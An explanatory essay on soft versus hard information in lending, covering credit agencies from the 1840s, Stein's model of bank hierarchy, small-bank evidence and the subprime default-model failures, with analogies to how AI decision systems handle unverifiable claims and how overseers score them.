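# What AI decision systems lose when soft information cannot be verified

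## Hard information, soft information and where an AI system meets them

Soft information is knowledge that its holder can act on but cannot prove to anyone else. In the usual example, from banking, a loan officer has dealt with a shop owner for years and has come to believe she is honest, but has no document that would show this to a stranger. The owner's payment history is hard information, because a clerk can send it across the country and expect any reader to understand it the same way. Economists adopted the distinction to explain why some lenders rely on personal acquaintance and others on scores, and have since applied it to venture capital, municipal bonds and real estate.

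AI systems that make or advise on decisions also have to deal with soft information. People tell these systems things the systems cannot check, and the systems form judgments their supervisors cannot check. How much weight should such a system give to context it cannot confirm? How can anyone get honest reports of that context? If supervisors accept only justifications they can check, do they reject good judgment along with bad? Lenders have faced versions of these questions since at least the 1840s, so there is some experience to draw on.

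### What makes information soft

Liberti and Petersen (2018) give the most careful definitions in *Information*, a survey of the finance literature. The first of their three tests is form. Hard information nearly always arrives as numbers, such as sales, stock returns or a count of payments made on time, while soft information tends to arrive as text or talk, such as opinions, rumours or a manager's account of what the firm will do next year. Form is the weakest of the three tests, as they more or less concede, because computers store text as numbers and anyone can turn a paragraph into a score. Their concern is how much valuable information is lost in the conversion. Language models have weakened the test further because they can read an officer's notes as easily as a spreadsheet, though being able to read a note does not mean being able to confirm it.

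Whether information depends on context is a better test of softness than whether it is a number. Suppose a bank asks its officers to rate every borrower's honesty from 1 to 5. The rating is a number, but it is still soft. "Your interpretation of a 3 must be the same as mine," Liberti and Petersen write, and using a number doesn't ensure that. One officer might give a 3 to anybody who hasn't lied to him yet, while another gives it to people she would hesitate to lend to. To interpret the rating, the head office would need to know who gave it and what that officer had seen, and the number includes neither. A firm's sales of $10 million last year are hard information because people agree on what the figure means without knowing who recorded it.

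Their last test is whether one person can collect the information and another decide on it. Someone who knows in advance what to ask and how the answer will be used can leave the collecting to a clerk or a phone app. A lot of soft information doesn't work like that, because the collector only finds out later which part mattered. An officer considering a bigger loan might remember how the borrower talked about a supplier two years earlier, a detail no form asked for. So the person who gathers soft information is often the person who decides. Stein (2015), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Small Firms*, takes his definition of soft information from Friedrich Hayek, who in 1945 described knowledge that cannot reach a central authority in statistical form. Stein argues that people gather less of it when they lack the authority to act on it.

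Hard and soft information are the ends of a continuum, and most information falls between them. Audited accounts are near the hard end, an owner's estimate of what her unsold stock is worth is softer, and a hunch about her character is at the soft end. A useful working definition of soft information is information whose meaning depends partly on who gathered it and in what context, and which its holder cannot prove to a third party.

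Hard information can still be false. Balance sheets are a classic example of hard information, and firms manipulate them. Liberti and Petersen argue that a lender can apply a transparent rule to reported numbers only if faking them costs a lot compared with what the borrower gains. Otherwise, the lender has a reason to keep the rule vague or to mix some soft information back in. That may be part of why nobody can fully reproduce a firm's credit rating from its published accounts.

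A fact is observable if the people involved can see it, and verifiable if an outsider, such as a court, can confirm it. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) model a supplier that makes a good for another firm, which promises a bonus if the good turns out to be of high value. Both firms can observe the value, but a court cannot verify it and so will not enforce the promise. The buyer therefore pays the bonus only if the future relationship is worth more to it than the money it would save by reneging. The supplier's effort is hidden even from the buyer.

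In lending, a branch manager might sit in on the officer's meeting with a borrower and form the same good impression. Two people have now observed the borrower's apparent honesty, but the head office still has only their word for it, and both could have a motive to vouch for the borrower.

Hardening means turning soft information into a score or record that others can use, usually with some loss. The loss is often worth accepting. Hard information is easy to process and store, and it remains available after the person who collected it leaves. It also let American consumer credit grow from a local business in the 1950s, when lenders relied on personal contact, into a national one that reached many more households. It can save time as well. Liberti and Petersen cite a randomised trial by Paravisini and Schoar in which credit committees spent less time on each file once they had scores. Every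 loan decision reduces a great deal of knowledge to a yes or a no, which does little harm if the decision is the last step. It becomes a problem when later decision-makers see only the yes. In a 1992 model by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, people who can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them end up ignoring their own knowledge and following the crowd.

### The mercantile agencies

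The first large attempt to harden soft information came out of American wholesale trade. Merchants sold on credit, mostly to people they knew, but better transport and communications brought orders from strangers in distant towns. In 1841 Lewis Tappan, a New York textile merchant whose business had failed in the panic of 1837, founded the Mercantile Agency (later R.G. Dun, then Dun & Bradstreet) to tell merchants which strangers they could trust.

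Tappan's information about strangers came from people who lived near them. *The Narrative and the Algorithm* (Lipartito, 2011) describes how local attorneys sent written reports to New York, where clerks entered them in huge ledgers and read them out to subscribers who came in with a valid ticket. The attorneys were unpaid, but they expected the agency to send them the job of collecting the debt when a debtor failed, which could be lucrative. The people supplying the soft information therefore stood to gain if the people they described failed. Retailers complained about this continually, and Dun eventually replaced the attorneys with salaried employees. Businesses also couldn't get copies of their own reports. *Clarke has obtained Reports*, a conference paper on Dun's South Carolina ledgers, describes business owners who enlisted relatives and friendly creditors to fight unfavorable reports.

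Subscribers couldn't check a report when they shipped the goods, but they could check it afterwards, and Tappan made this a selling point. Bunk's *Rate the Room*, an excerpt from a history of credit rating, reproduces his early advertisement. It invited merchants to bring in a list of the bad debts they had made since the agency opened and see, free of charge, how those debtors had stood on its books at the time of sale. This was a decent test, but it could detect only merchants the agency had wrongly praised, not honest merchants it had wrongly condemned, so an agency that condemned everybody would have passed.

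Reading ledgers aloud was slow. In 1857 a competitor, John Bradstreet, published a book of coded ratings, and Dun followed with its own. Subscribers could now look up two scores for a distant firm, one for "pecuniary strength" (roughly net worth) and one for general credit (the ability and willingness to repay). A merchant could decide on a loan without meeting the customer or the informant.

Liberti and Petersen treat this as a very early form of hard information, though the details in Lipartito suggest that it was still close to the soft end of the continuum. Most of the rated firms kept rudimentary books or none, so even the net worth figure was a local agent's judgment. For the credit score, Dun believed it could not give a small shopkeeper an A when A was also the top mark for a giant like Marshall Field, the Chicago merchant. But a lower mark made the shopkeeper look less willing to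 pay, which may have been false. As with the honesty score, people could not tell what the letter meant. There was also little evidence that the ratings predicted failure, or that two agencies would rate the same firm the same way.

The fuller reports stayed in the office, and subscribers paid extra to see them. According to Liberti and Petersen, Bruce Carruthers and Barry Cohen found in 2001 that these private reports predicted business failures better than the published ratings did. The reports may have caused some of the failures they predicted, because a merchant with a bad report lost his credit. But a bad rating could also cut off his credit, so this doesn't easily explain why the reports predicted failures better.

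A better reason for caution is that the agencies didn't want to publish a rating that made the reports unnecessary. A subscriber can pass a hard score to a friend, who then doesn't pay for it. Dun priced its rating books so that they would not undercut the detailed reports, and it warned clients against treating the ratings as a simple scoring method. It also had to consider libel suits. So the gap between report and rating includes both the information lost in hardening and whatever the agency chose to hold back, and the evidence doesn't separate the two.

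How far soft information can be hardened seems to depend a good deal on who is willing to share data. Department stores agreed to pool their customers' payment records, banks and card networks later did the same on a vast scale, and American consumer credit came to rely on a numerical score. Wholesalers mostly refused to reveal their best customers to rivals. According to Lipartito, Dun & Bradstreet still conducted about 4 million interviews in 2001, compared with 94,000 cases of shared trade data.

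### A hundred borrowers with the same score

A hypothetical example shows what soft information can be worth. A lender has 100 applicants with identical credit scores. Ninety will repay, earning the lender 5 each, and ten will default, costing it 50 each. If the lender approves everyone, it gains 450 and loses 500, for a net loss of 50. A lender that uses only the score can't tell the applicants apart, so it refuses them all, including the ninety who would have repaid.

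The lender now adds an officer who knows these people. She approves 81 of the good borrowers and 3 of the bad ones. The lender makes 405 on the first group and loses 150 on the second, for a profit of 255. She turns away nine people who would have repaid, and with a flawless judge the lender would have earned 450.

| Who gets a loan | Good borrowers | Bad borrowers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90 | 10 | −50 |
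| No one (score only) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The officer's choices | 81 | 3 | +255 |
| The same, with 8 bad borrowers | 81 | 8 | +5 |
| The same, with 9 bad borrowers | 81 | 9 | −45 |

If she still approves 81 good borrowers, the lender breaks even when she also approves 405 divided by 50, or about 8, bad ones. Beyond that, the lender should ignore her judgment. In general, if she approves a share *g* of the good borrowers and a share *b* of the bad, the lender makes 450*g* − 500*b*, which is positive whenever *b* is less than nine-tenths of *g*. She needs to be only slightly more likely to approve a good borrower than a bad one, because lending to everyone was already close to breaking even. If each default cost 100 instead of 50, she could approve only 4 bad borrowers. Real officers may not be accurate enough to make the lender money, since in the studies that Liberti and Petersen survey, officers'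 discretion mostly failed to improve the decision.

The lender's results depend on the officer's incentives as well as her accuracy. Suppose she earns a commission on every loan and approves 6 borrowers she knows to be bad risks, in addition to the 3 she misjudged. With 9 bad borrowers, the lender would have done better to refuse everyone, even though the officer judges character as well as before. Economists call this an agency problem, a conflict between the interests of the decision-maker and those of the party who bears the result.

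The head office can't distinguish the honest officer from the one chasing commission on the day she signs the forms, but it can later by comparing their defaults. A little under 4 percent of the honest officer's loans go bad, compared with exactly 10 percent of the other's, which is the same rate as lending without any judgment. But no one learns that nine of the borrowers the honest officer refused were good, because they never got a loan to repay. For the same reason, an officer who turned people down out of spite or laziness would be hard to catch from defaults.

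### Two positions for an AI system

An AI system can stand in either of two places in this story.

An AI system can be in the position of the head office, receiving claims it has no way to confirm. A lender's model might receive an officer's note that a borrower is honest, or a chatbot might get a question about drug doses from someone who says she is a nurse. If the system ignores all such claims, it can't distinguish between borrowers with identical scores, and it turns away real nurses along with everyone else. If it accepts them all, anyone can get the answer meant for a nurse by claiming to be one.

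An AI system can also be in the loan officer's position. Suppose a model reads a long case file and concludes from many faint cues that an applicant will repay. The overseer, meaning whoever must approve, reward or correct a decision without having the decider's information, sees the conclusion and whatever reasons the model gives. If she acts only on reasons she can confirm, and she can confirm only the score, the lender in the example goes from 255 back to zero. If she trusts the model's judgment, the lender may gain 255 or lose 45, and she won't know which until the loans come due. A single system can easily be in both positions, relying on a user's claim that it can't verify and then giving its developers a judgment that they can't check.

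Applying the lending research to AI systems is an analogy. The research is about people with salaries, friends and careers, and it doesn't show that a model will skew its judgments the way a loan officer on commission might.

The comparison may also fail in one respect, because developers can copy a model, test it and retrain it. They can routinely put a model through the same interview a thousand times, changing one detail each time, to find out what it is responding to, which a bank cannot do with its officer. They can also run Tappan's test properly, by giving a copy of the model old files on both good and bad debts and comparing its answers with what happened. The model's judgment about any one borrower would still be soft, but an outsider could confirm its numerical record over a thousand borrowers. If that record is poor, developers can retrain the model and try again.

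That could make the problem much less serious, at least in lending, where every loan has a due date and someone records whether it was repaid. It would help much less with judgments whose outcomes nobody records. Copying the same model to every branch also repeats its mistakes in every town, whereas a loan officer with a blind spot misjudges borrowers in only one.

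## A loan officer in a large bank: Stein's model of wasted knowledge

The officer who earned her lender 255 already knew all hundred borrowers. Getting to know people that well takes years, and an officer who expects someone else to make the decision may not bother. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein 2000), published in a journal in 2002, models this problem.

Stein wanted to explain a pattern in bank mergers. When a large bank bought a small one, the combined bank tended to cut its lending to small businesses, even though the loans it cut weren't especially bad and other local banks picked up many of them. Stein attributed the cuts to the softness of the information used in small-business lending. The usual explanation, that a big bank can't do so many different things well, didn't account for why large banks could run both credit cards and currency trading.

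### Little Rock and Tulsa

Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, who decides which small businesses deserve loans. If he runs his own small bank, he can lend based on whatever he learns about them. If he works for a large bank, he might spend a year getting to know the town's shopkeepers, only for head office to decide that prospects are better in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and move his budget there. He can't act on what he knows or prove it to anyone who could, so the year's work is wasted. An officer who expects this will put less effort into learning about local businesses.

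The loan officer could tell head office that Little Rock is full of good borrowers, but he would say so even if it were false, because every officer wants a bigger budget. Economists call this cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check.

Besides Hayek's idea of local knowledge, Stein drew on a 1997 paper by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority, which a boss lacks if only her subordinates have the information. In their model, subordinates without authority generally have less motive to learn. In Stein's model, a loan officer without authority gathers less of the information he can't prove, though he may gather more of the kind he can. That would explain why large banks have more trouble with small-business loans than with mortgages.

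### What the knowledge is worth

The bank in the model has two divisions, say Little Rock and Tulsa, each with a manager and two possible projects. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. The bank has four units of capital, and a project can take zero, one or two of them. Let *g*(1) and *g*(2) be the profit from a good project that gets one or two units, and *b*(1) the profit from a bad project that gets one. Stein suggests 0.10, 0.19 and 0.05 as reasonable values. If a unit is $1 million, the first million in a good project earns $100,000 and the second earns $90,000, while a million in a bad project earns $50,000, so the bank earns more by moving money from bad projects to good ones.

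A manager who puts in the effort may find out which of his projects are good. Bonuses don't affect him. He always wants more capital, but also wants to invest whatever he gets as profitably as he can.

Under local authority, each manager gets two units whatever happens and decides how to use them. If his projects are both good or both bad, he does best to give one unit to each, which is also what he would do if he knew nothing. Knowledge helps him only if one project is good and the other bad, which happens half the time. He can then put both units into the good one and earn *g*(2) instead of *g*(1) + *b*(1). His average gain from being informed, *D*, is therefore

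*D* = (*g*(2) − *g*(1) − *b*(1)) / 2

With Stein's numbers, *D* is 0.02, or $20,000.

In a hierarchy, a chief executive can move capital between the divisions. She has four projects to watch, so she learns less about each. With probability *q* her research succeeds and she learns whether either division has two good projects, but she can't tell a division with one good project from a division with none. If only Tulsa has two good projects, she gives it all four units. A Little Rock manager who knows which of his two projects is the good one then has no capital to invest in it. This happens to him with probability *q*/4, since Tulsa has two good projects a quarter of the time. His gain from being informed falls to (1 − *q*/4)*D*, which is $15,000 if the chief executive's research always succeeds.

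The manager loses at most a quarter of his motive. How much damage this does depends on how strongly he responds. The table uses Stein's formulas and numbers, and assumes that the chief executive's research always succeeds.

| Who divides the $4 million | What the managers know | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No one (an equal split) | Nothing | $300,000 |
| No one (an equal split) | Their own projects | $340,000 |
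| The chief executive | Nothing | $317,500 |
| The chief executive | Their own projects | $347,500 |

If the managers know their projects either way, the hierarchy earns $7,500 more, because it can also send money to Tulsa. Now suppose that learning is all or nothing, and that a manager learns about his projects only if doing so improves his results by some minimum amount. If the minimum is $10,000, he learns under both arrangements and the hierarchy earns more. If it is $30,000, he never learns, and the hierarchy still earns more because at least the chief executive knows something. Local authority earns more only if the minimum is between $15,000 and $20,000, because he then learns in his own bank but not in the large one. That range is fairly narrow, and the model can't be used to estimate how many real officers are in it.

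Stein gives two reasons to doubt that the chief executive could stop managers from exaggerating by threatening to punish them. To punish them, she would have to withhold capital from projects that deserve it. And if the threat made everyone honest, she would have no reason to keep doing the research that catches liars.

The chief executive's effort to research projects also depends on how much her division managers know. Taking money from a division sacrifices more profit when its manager knows his projects than when he is guessing, so her research is worth less if the managers are well informed. A firm can therefore settle into a "control-freak" culture, in which she intervenes often and the managers stop trying to learn about their projects, or a "laissez-faire" culture, in which she rarely intervenes and they keep trying. Either can persist even if the other would be more profitable. Stein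 concludes that extra layers of management do more harm when information is soft.

### When the manager can prove it

The result reverses if the manager can sometimes prove what he has found, as a mortgage officer can by sending head office an applicant's tax returns. In this version the chief executive does no research of her own, and a manager who has learned about his projects can prove what he learned with probability *z*. If he proves that both projects are good and the other manager shows her nothing, she gives him at least three of the four units. His gain from being informed now exceeds *D* + *z*/4.

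The second term is usually far larger than the first. *D* measures a better return on the same capital, while *z*/4 measures extra capital, and a manager who wants to run a big division values all of that extra capital. If he can always prove his findings, *z*/4 is 0.25, so on average his research gets him $250,000 more to invest, compared with a *D* of $20,000. Even if he can prove them only 8 percent of the time, the second term is as large as the first. He therefore works harder than he would in a bank of his own.

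A manager who can prove that both of his projects are bad keeps quiet. The chief executive can't conclude from his silence that they are bad, because he might have found nothing, or found something he couldn't prove. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he has proof of something. By Bayes' rule, his silence raises the probability that both projects are bad from 25 to 40 percent. This hurts him less than proof would, and it would have happened even if he had done no research. Research can only help him, since he shows her only the good results.

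When findings can be proved, the hierarchy beats local authority regardless of the model's other parameters. Stein admits this result is probably too strong, because the model leaves out other things a manager might do better with more control.

The managers in this version can't choose what kind of information to look for, but real ones often can. Stein's example is the head of an academic department who has already decided to offer someone tenure and then collects outside letters, which may tell him nothing new, to persuade the dean. Stein supposes that research aimed at proof succeeds only a fraction β as often as research that isn't. A manager gains *D* from soft knowledge and at least β(*D* + *z*/4) from seeking proof. With Stein's numbers and *z* equal to 1, he seeks proof whenever β is above 0.02/0.27, or about 7 percent.

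The bank also benefits from proof, because the chief executive can use it to move money. But on the same numbers, the bank comes out ahead only if β is above roughly 75 percent. Between 7 percent and that level, managers produce well-documented reports, and the bank would earn more if they didn't. The managers may be working very hard, but any money Little Rock wins comes from Tulsa, so the bank gains only the difference in returns. US subprime lenders came under a related pressure before 2007, when the investors who bought their loans priced only what the lenders could report.

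### Small banks and large banks

A small bank resembles the case of local authority in Stein's model, since its loan officer may also be its president. *Does function follow organizational form?* (Berger, Miller and colleagues, 2005), which Stein co-wrote, tested the model on a Federal Reserve survey of firms with fewer than 500 employees. The study matched 1,131 firms to the banks that had made their most recent loans, mostly in 1993 and 1994. Half the firms had assets of $680,000 or less, and 43 percent answered the survey without consulting any financial records, which suggests that many kept none.

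Firms choose their banks, so a simple comparison could mislead. An owner with an MBA might find a large bank more receptive and also prefer sending spreadsheets to visiting a branch. Berger and colleagues therefore wanted to isolate firms that had little choice. Some states had long restricted branching, which kept their banks small, while some towns had hardly any small banks left. The researchers used the state rules and the median size of local banks to predict the size of each firm's bank, then examined how borrowing varied with that predicted size. The table compares banks at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the sample, which had $163 million and $7.69 billion in assets.

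| | Smaller bank | Larger bank |
|---|---|---|
| Firm deals with the bank mainly by phone or mail | 15% | 38% |
| Length of the relationship | 8.8 years | 4.5 years |
| Bank is the firm's only lender | 74% | 27% |
| Share of suppliers' credit that the firm pays late | 26% | 43% |

The predicted distance between firm and bank also more than doubled. These results fit the idea that loan officers get to know their borrowers in small banks but mostly don't in large ones.

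The last row matters most because it bears on whether firms could get the money they needed. In their 2002 working paper, the researchers calculate that a shop that gives up a typical discount for prompt payment is in effect borrowing from its supplier at 43.5 percent a year, so a firm that delays paying its suppliers has probably run out of bank credit. But this is also one of the weaker results. It rests on 546 firms and appears only after the correction for choice of bank. When the researchers used the state branching rules alone to make that correction, the estimate fell by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. The corrected effect for distance nearly disappears unless the analysis also accounts for how many branches the bank has nearby. The findings on length of relationship and on having a single lender hold up better.

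Ownership might explain the pattern just as well as authority does. In a sample of small Texas banks, officers and directors owned nearly 70 percent of the stock on average, and people may take more care over loans when the money is largely theirs. Berger and colleagues had no data on ownership and couldn't separate the two explanations. They had stronger evidence against a third explanation, that large banks have better technology, such as scoring systems that small banks can't afford. A holding company could share the cost of such a system among its banks, yet the size of the rest of the holding company made almost no difference to how a bank lent. Stein's model predicts this if the holding company leaves lending decisions to each bank.

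*How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) comes closer to isolating the effect of hierarchy, because it compares roughly 2,000 branches of one large Indian bank, so bank size doesn't vary. The bank upgraded a branch once its deposits and loans had stayed above a threshold for eight quarters in a row, and the upgrade added a more senior manager on top. For loans small enough for the lowest layer to approve, new lending fell by 9.9 percent after an upgrade, relative to other branches in the same district. Delinquencies on these loans rose by 30 percent, and returns fell by 15 percent. Upgraded branches made more of the larger loans, which they could now approve themselves instead of sending them to a regional office.

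In states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services, the extra layer did much less harm. Officers can use their discretion to take bribes for loans as well as to judge character, so removing it has some benefit there. Skrastins and Vig also can't tell whether officers learned less after an upgrade, as Stein would predict, or learned just as much but lost the information in passing it up the hierarchy. A Chinese reform gives some support to the first explanation. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that banks' internal risk ratings predicted loan outcomes better after the banks gave individual officers more authority in 2002 and 2003. But the ratings were also better when the officer and the branch president had worked together longer, which suggests that communication matters too.

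The small-bank advantage seems to have lasted. Berger, Bouwman and Kim (2017), in *Small Bank Comparative Advantages in Alleviating Financial Constraints and Providing Liquidity Insurance*, used monthly surveys from 1993 to 2012 that asked business owners whether they had been able to borrow what they needed. Owners with more small-bank branches nearby were more likely to say they had, particularly in bad economic times, and the difference neither grew nor shrank over the long run. The researchers acknowledge in their 2016 draft that the main comparison doesn't directly show causation.

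The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, surveyed about 1,300 banks in 2022 and found that large and small ones still worked differently. According to its *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024), the person deciding on a loan met the applicant at nine in ten small banks and four in ten large ones. Most large banks considered credit bureau information the most important part of an application for a small loan, compared with one in ten small banks. But more than half of large banks could approve a small, simple loan within a day, and large banks were more willing than small ones to lend $25,000 or less without collateral.

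So a town that loses its small banks doesn't necessarily lose its small businesses. Large banks can lend to them through leasing or credit scoring, and the states that loosened their banking laws saw more new firms even as small banks declined. Berger and colleagues point out that looser laws also increased competition, which may itself have helped firms. Firms with a good owner but poor records are the most likely to lose out.

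### A trained model in Little Rock

Stein's results depend on an officer whose behaviour follows what pays him, and whose pay doesn't quite match what the bank wants. A language model that assesses loan applications has no empire to build, but its developers score its outputs during training, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This score, called a reward, could produce both of Stein's conditions in the model, whether or not the model wants anything.

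The over-documentation result seems to carry over most easily to AI systems. If an overseer gives high scores only to recommendations whose reasons she can confirm, training will favour reasons drawn from payment histories, even for borrowers whose payment history is irrelevant. Researchers who trained models to give checkable answers have measured a similar loss, a drop in accuracy called the legibility tax.

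The Little Rock result carries over less well because it depends on an officer who looks ahead and gets discouraged. If a bank ignores a finished model's advice but doesn't retrain the model, its next assessment will be no less careful. A similar problem could arise during training, though. If the overseer gives a zero to every judgment she can't confirm, right and wrong judgments score the same, so training does nothing to improve the model's judgment on these questions. The model might still judge well because of what it learned from other training.

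Silence about bad news should be easier to deal with in AI systems. Stein's managers can hide bad news because the chief executive can't tell whether they found anything. Developers can log every document a model opened, though they can't always tell from the log what it concluded.

Stein's most important assumption is that managers don't respond to bonuses, which means the bank can't simply pay them for good loans. He calls this assumption extreme even for people, and it is false for a trained model because developers choose the reward. They can score the model on whether borrowers repaid, so that a correct judgment earns the same score whether or not anyone could have confirmed it beforehand. But this works only if the overseer can wait for the outcome before scoring. A better reward also wouldn't fix the loss of information in the Indian branches if it happened mainly in passing the information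 upward.

Stein later argued that a large bank can't credibly promise to leave local budgets alone, because being able to move capital around is part of the reason for being large. An officer in such a bank has to learn his trade knowing that head office may overrule him. Developers can instead train a model by having it decide thousands of old applications on its own, with a score for how each loan turned out, and then put it to work under a person who has the last word. Its skill wouldn't depend on how much authority it has in the job. But old files contain only what somebody wrote down, so a model trained on them could become very good at reading an officer's notes without learning which questions to ask a shopkeeper.

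## US subprime mortgages, 1997 to 2006: pricing only what could be reported

A model trained on old loan files also depends on how the lender chose its borrowers. Lenders in the American subprime mortgage market changed how they chose theirs, and a statistical model fitted to the earlier loans missed more than half of the defaults on loans made in 2004.

Subprime borrowers were mostly people with some recent trouble on their credit record. Lenders could sell their mortgages through securitization, in which an issuer pools many loans and sells investors claims on the payments. The share of new subprime loans sold this way rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006. Investors judged the loans largely by two numbers, the borrower's FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio. A FICO score is a credit score computed from a person's record of borrowing and repaying, and nearly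 all scores fall between 500 and 800. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the home's value, so a buyer who puts down 5 percent has a ratio of 95.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that lenders stopped collecting information that these numbers didn't capture, because investors wouldn't pay for it. Stein's loan officer loses interest in local knowledge because head office may overrule him, whereas the mortgage lender does so because somebody else will own the loan.

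### Why the lender stops paying for judgment

In the model of Rajan and his co-authors, a lender sees each applicant's hard information for free. At a cost *c*, mostly a loan officer's time, it can also get a soft signal, such as whether the applicant's job is shaky or an appraiser has inflated the house's value. The lender sells a fixed share of its loans, chosen at random. Investors price these loans using the hard information and the interest rate. They can't see the soft signal or whether the lender obtained one.

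The signal is worth buying only for applicants whose hard information is middling. With or without it, the lender would approve applicants with excellent hard information and refuse those with terrible hard information. For those in between, an officer can use the signal to weed out bad risks and spot unusually good ones, who would turn down the standard interest rate but accept a lower one.

The hundred borrowers with identical scores show how selling loans changes the lender's calculation. Suppose a default now costs 25 instead of 50, because the lender can sell the house. Lending to everyone earns 450 − 250 = 200. The officer approves 81 good borrowers and 3 bad ones, which earns 405 − 75 = 330. If she costs 50, the lender clears 280, so a lender that keeps its loans should employ her.

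Suppose investors buy some of the loans, trusting that she reviewed the applicants. The loans she approves earn an average of 330/84, or about 3.93, so investors pay that premium for any loan with this score. A lender that dismisses her without telling investors can collect the same premium on loans to the 16 applicants she would have refused.

| Share of loans sold | Profit with the officer | Profit without her |
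|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 200 |
| 25% | 280 | 248 |
| 50% | 280 | 296 |
| All | 280 | 393 |

The officer stops being worth her cost once the lender sells more than about 41 percent of its loans. But the lender can't keep making 393, because the model's rational investors work out that nobody is screening and cut the premium to 2, the average for an unscreened loan. A lender that sells everything then makes 200. Bringing the officer back would lower that to 118, from 84 loans at a premium of 2, less her cost. If the lender could prove to investors that it screened, it would make 80 more than the 200, but it has no way to prove this.

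Rajan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Lenders use soft information efficiently only if the share of loans they sell is low enough. If they sell every loan, the only equilibrium is to rely on hard information alone. Letting lenders choose which loans to keep doesn't solve the problem, because they would keep the best and sell the ones they knew to be bad.

The model leaves out the benefits of selling loans, which frees a lender's capital and spreads the risk. Bhidé (2017) argues that limiting the information originators use helps make securitization possible on a large scale. These benefits may therefore have justified the loss of judgment, at least if everyone involved knew about that loss.

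### Interest rates begin to follow the score

If lenders had stopped using soft information, borrowers with the same hard information should have started getting similar interest rates. The researchers tested this on a database covering more than 90 percent of securitized subprime loans and reported results for first-time home purchases. Credit score and loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006.

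Those figures come from the January 2009 draft. *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust* (Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, 2013), a chapter that Seru and Vig co-wrote, cites a later version with figures of 9 percent for 1997 to 2000 as a whole and 46 percent for 2006. That rise is a little smaller but still very large.

Interest rates also converged fastest among the borrowers for whom lenders' judgment should have mattered most. The spread of rates shrank by about 6.8 percent a year for borrowers with credit scores below 600, compared with 2.5 percent for those with higher scores. Contract standardization alone does not obviously explain this difference.

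*The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), the published version of the paper by Rajan, Seru and Vig, reports that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as lenders securitized more loans. So at least some of the variation in 1997 rates that was later lost had carried information about who would repay. Some of it could also have come from haggling, or from brokers charging more to people who didn't shop around, and losing that part would have cost investors nothing.

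### A default model goes wrong

The researchers then built a default model much like those the rating agencies used. It used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and how much paperwork the borrower supplied to estimate the chance of default within two years. They fitted the model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans on average. They then used it to predict defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70 percent.

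The model predicted too few defaults in each of those years, and the gap tended to widen. It predicted that about 6 percent of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9 percent did. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. Among 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose scores were 70 points higher.

A bank would normally update its model, so the researchers refitted theirs each year on all the loans made up to then. They then tried adding each state's house-price growth over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table gives the average shortfall in predicted defaults, in percentage points.

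| Loans made in | Fitted to 1997–2000 only | Refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

After the correction for house prices, 59 percent of the refitted model's error remains for 2005 loans and 40 percent for 2006 loans.

Another comparison separated loans by whether borrowers had fully documented their income and assets. Full documentation left less for a loan officer to find out by judgment, so the model should have stayed more accurate for those loans. It did for loans made from 2003 onwards, but there was no significant difference in 2001 and 2002. Loans with and without full documentation were common in largely the same zip codes, so local slumps probably don't explain the gap.

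Finally, the researchers ran a placebo test on years when lenders' incentives hadn't changed much. They predicted defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000 from the loans of the preceding years, and the average error was close to zero. The result is reassuring, but the test wasn't very hard, since it covers only two years and a model can do well for a while if the economy stays much the same.

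### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship can break down when people's incentives change. He was writing about governments that used past data to forecast the effects of new policies, when those policies could change the behaviour that had produced the data. In the mortgage market, investors relied on the historical link between credit scores and defaults, which let lenders sell loans on the score alone. But that link had depended partly on lenders looking at more than the score.

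Nobody could have predicted this from the loan records, which include neither the officer's interviews nor the 16 people she refused. A model fitted to her lender's records would put the default rate at a little under 4 percent, which would be right while she worked there, but the rate rises to 10 percent after she leaves. The average credit score in the subprime data, one of the main hard measures, even improved during the boom, from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006.

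Investors could learn the truth from defaults, but that took time, and they could typically return a loan only if it defaulted in its first three months. Diamond and Rajan (Raghuram Rajan, not Uday Rajan of the default study) point out in *The Credit Crisis* (2008) that rising house prices weakened even this check, because a struggling owner could borrow against the gain and keep paying. They also note that banks kept a lot of the resulting securities themselves, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which lenders knowingly passed bad loans to strangers. They attribute this to bankers thinking the investments were worth the risk, in a culture that rewarded short-term returns.

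The rating agencies seem to have been slow to notice as well. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60 percent, but only in November 2007. The amount of loss protection on securities backed by 2005 and 2006 loans had little relation to how badly the default model underestimated defaults on those loans.

Adding data from earlier years wouldn't necessarily have helped, because it would have included more loans that somebody had screened, making the unscreened ones look safer than they were. Refitting the model on new loans helps eventually, but defaults take two years to appear in each year's loans, and by then lenders may have changed their habits again.

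### Other explanations

Falling house prices clearly caused many of the defaults, but they can't explain all of them. The national price index didn't show a two-year fall until August 2007, and the model was already failing to predict defaults on loans made well before that. State averages correct only crudely for price changes, because prices can collapse in one city while the state average holds steady.

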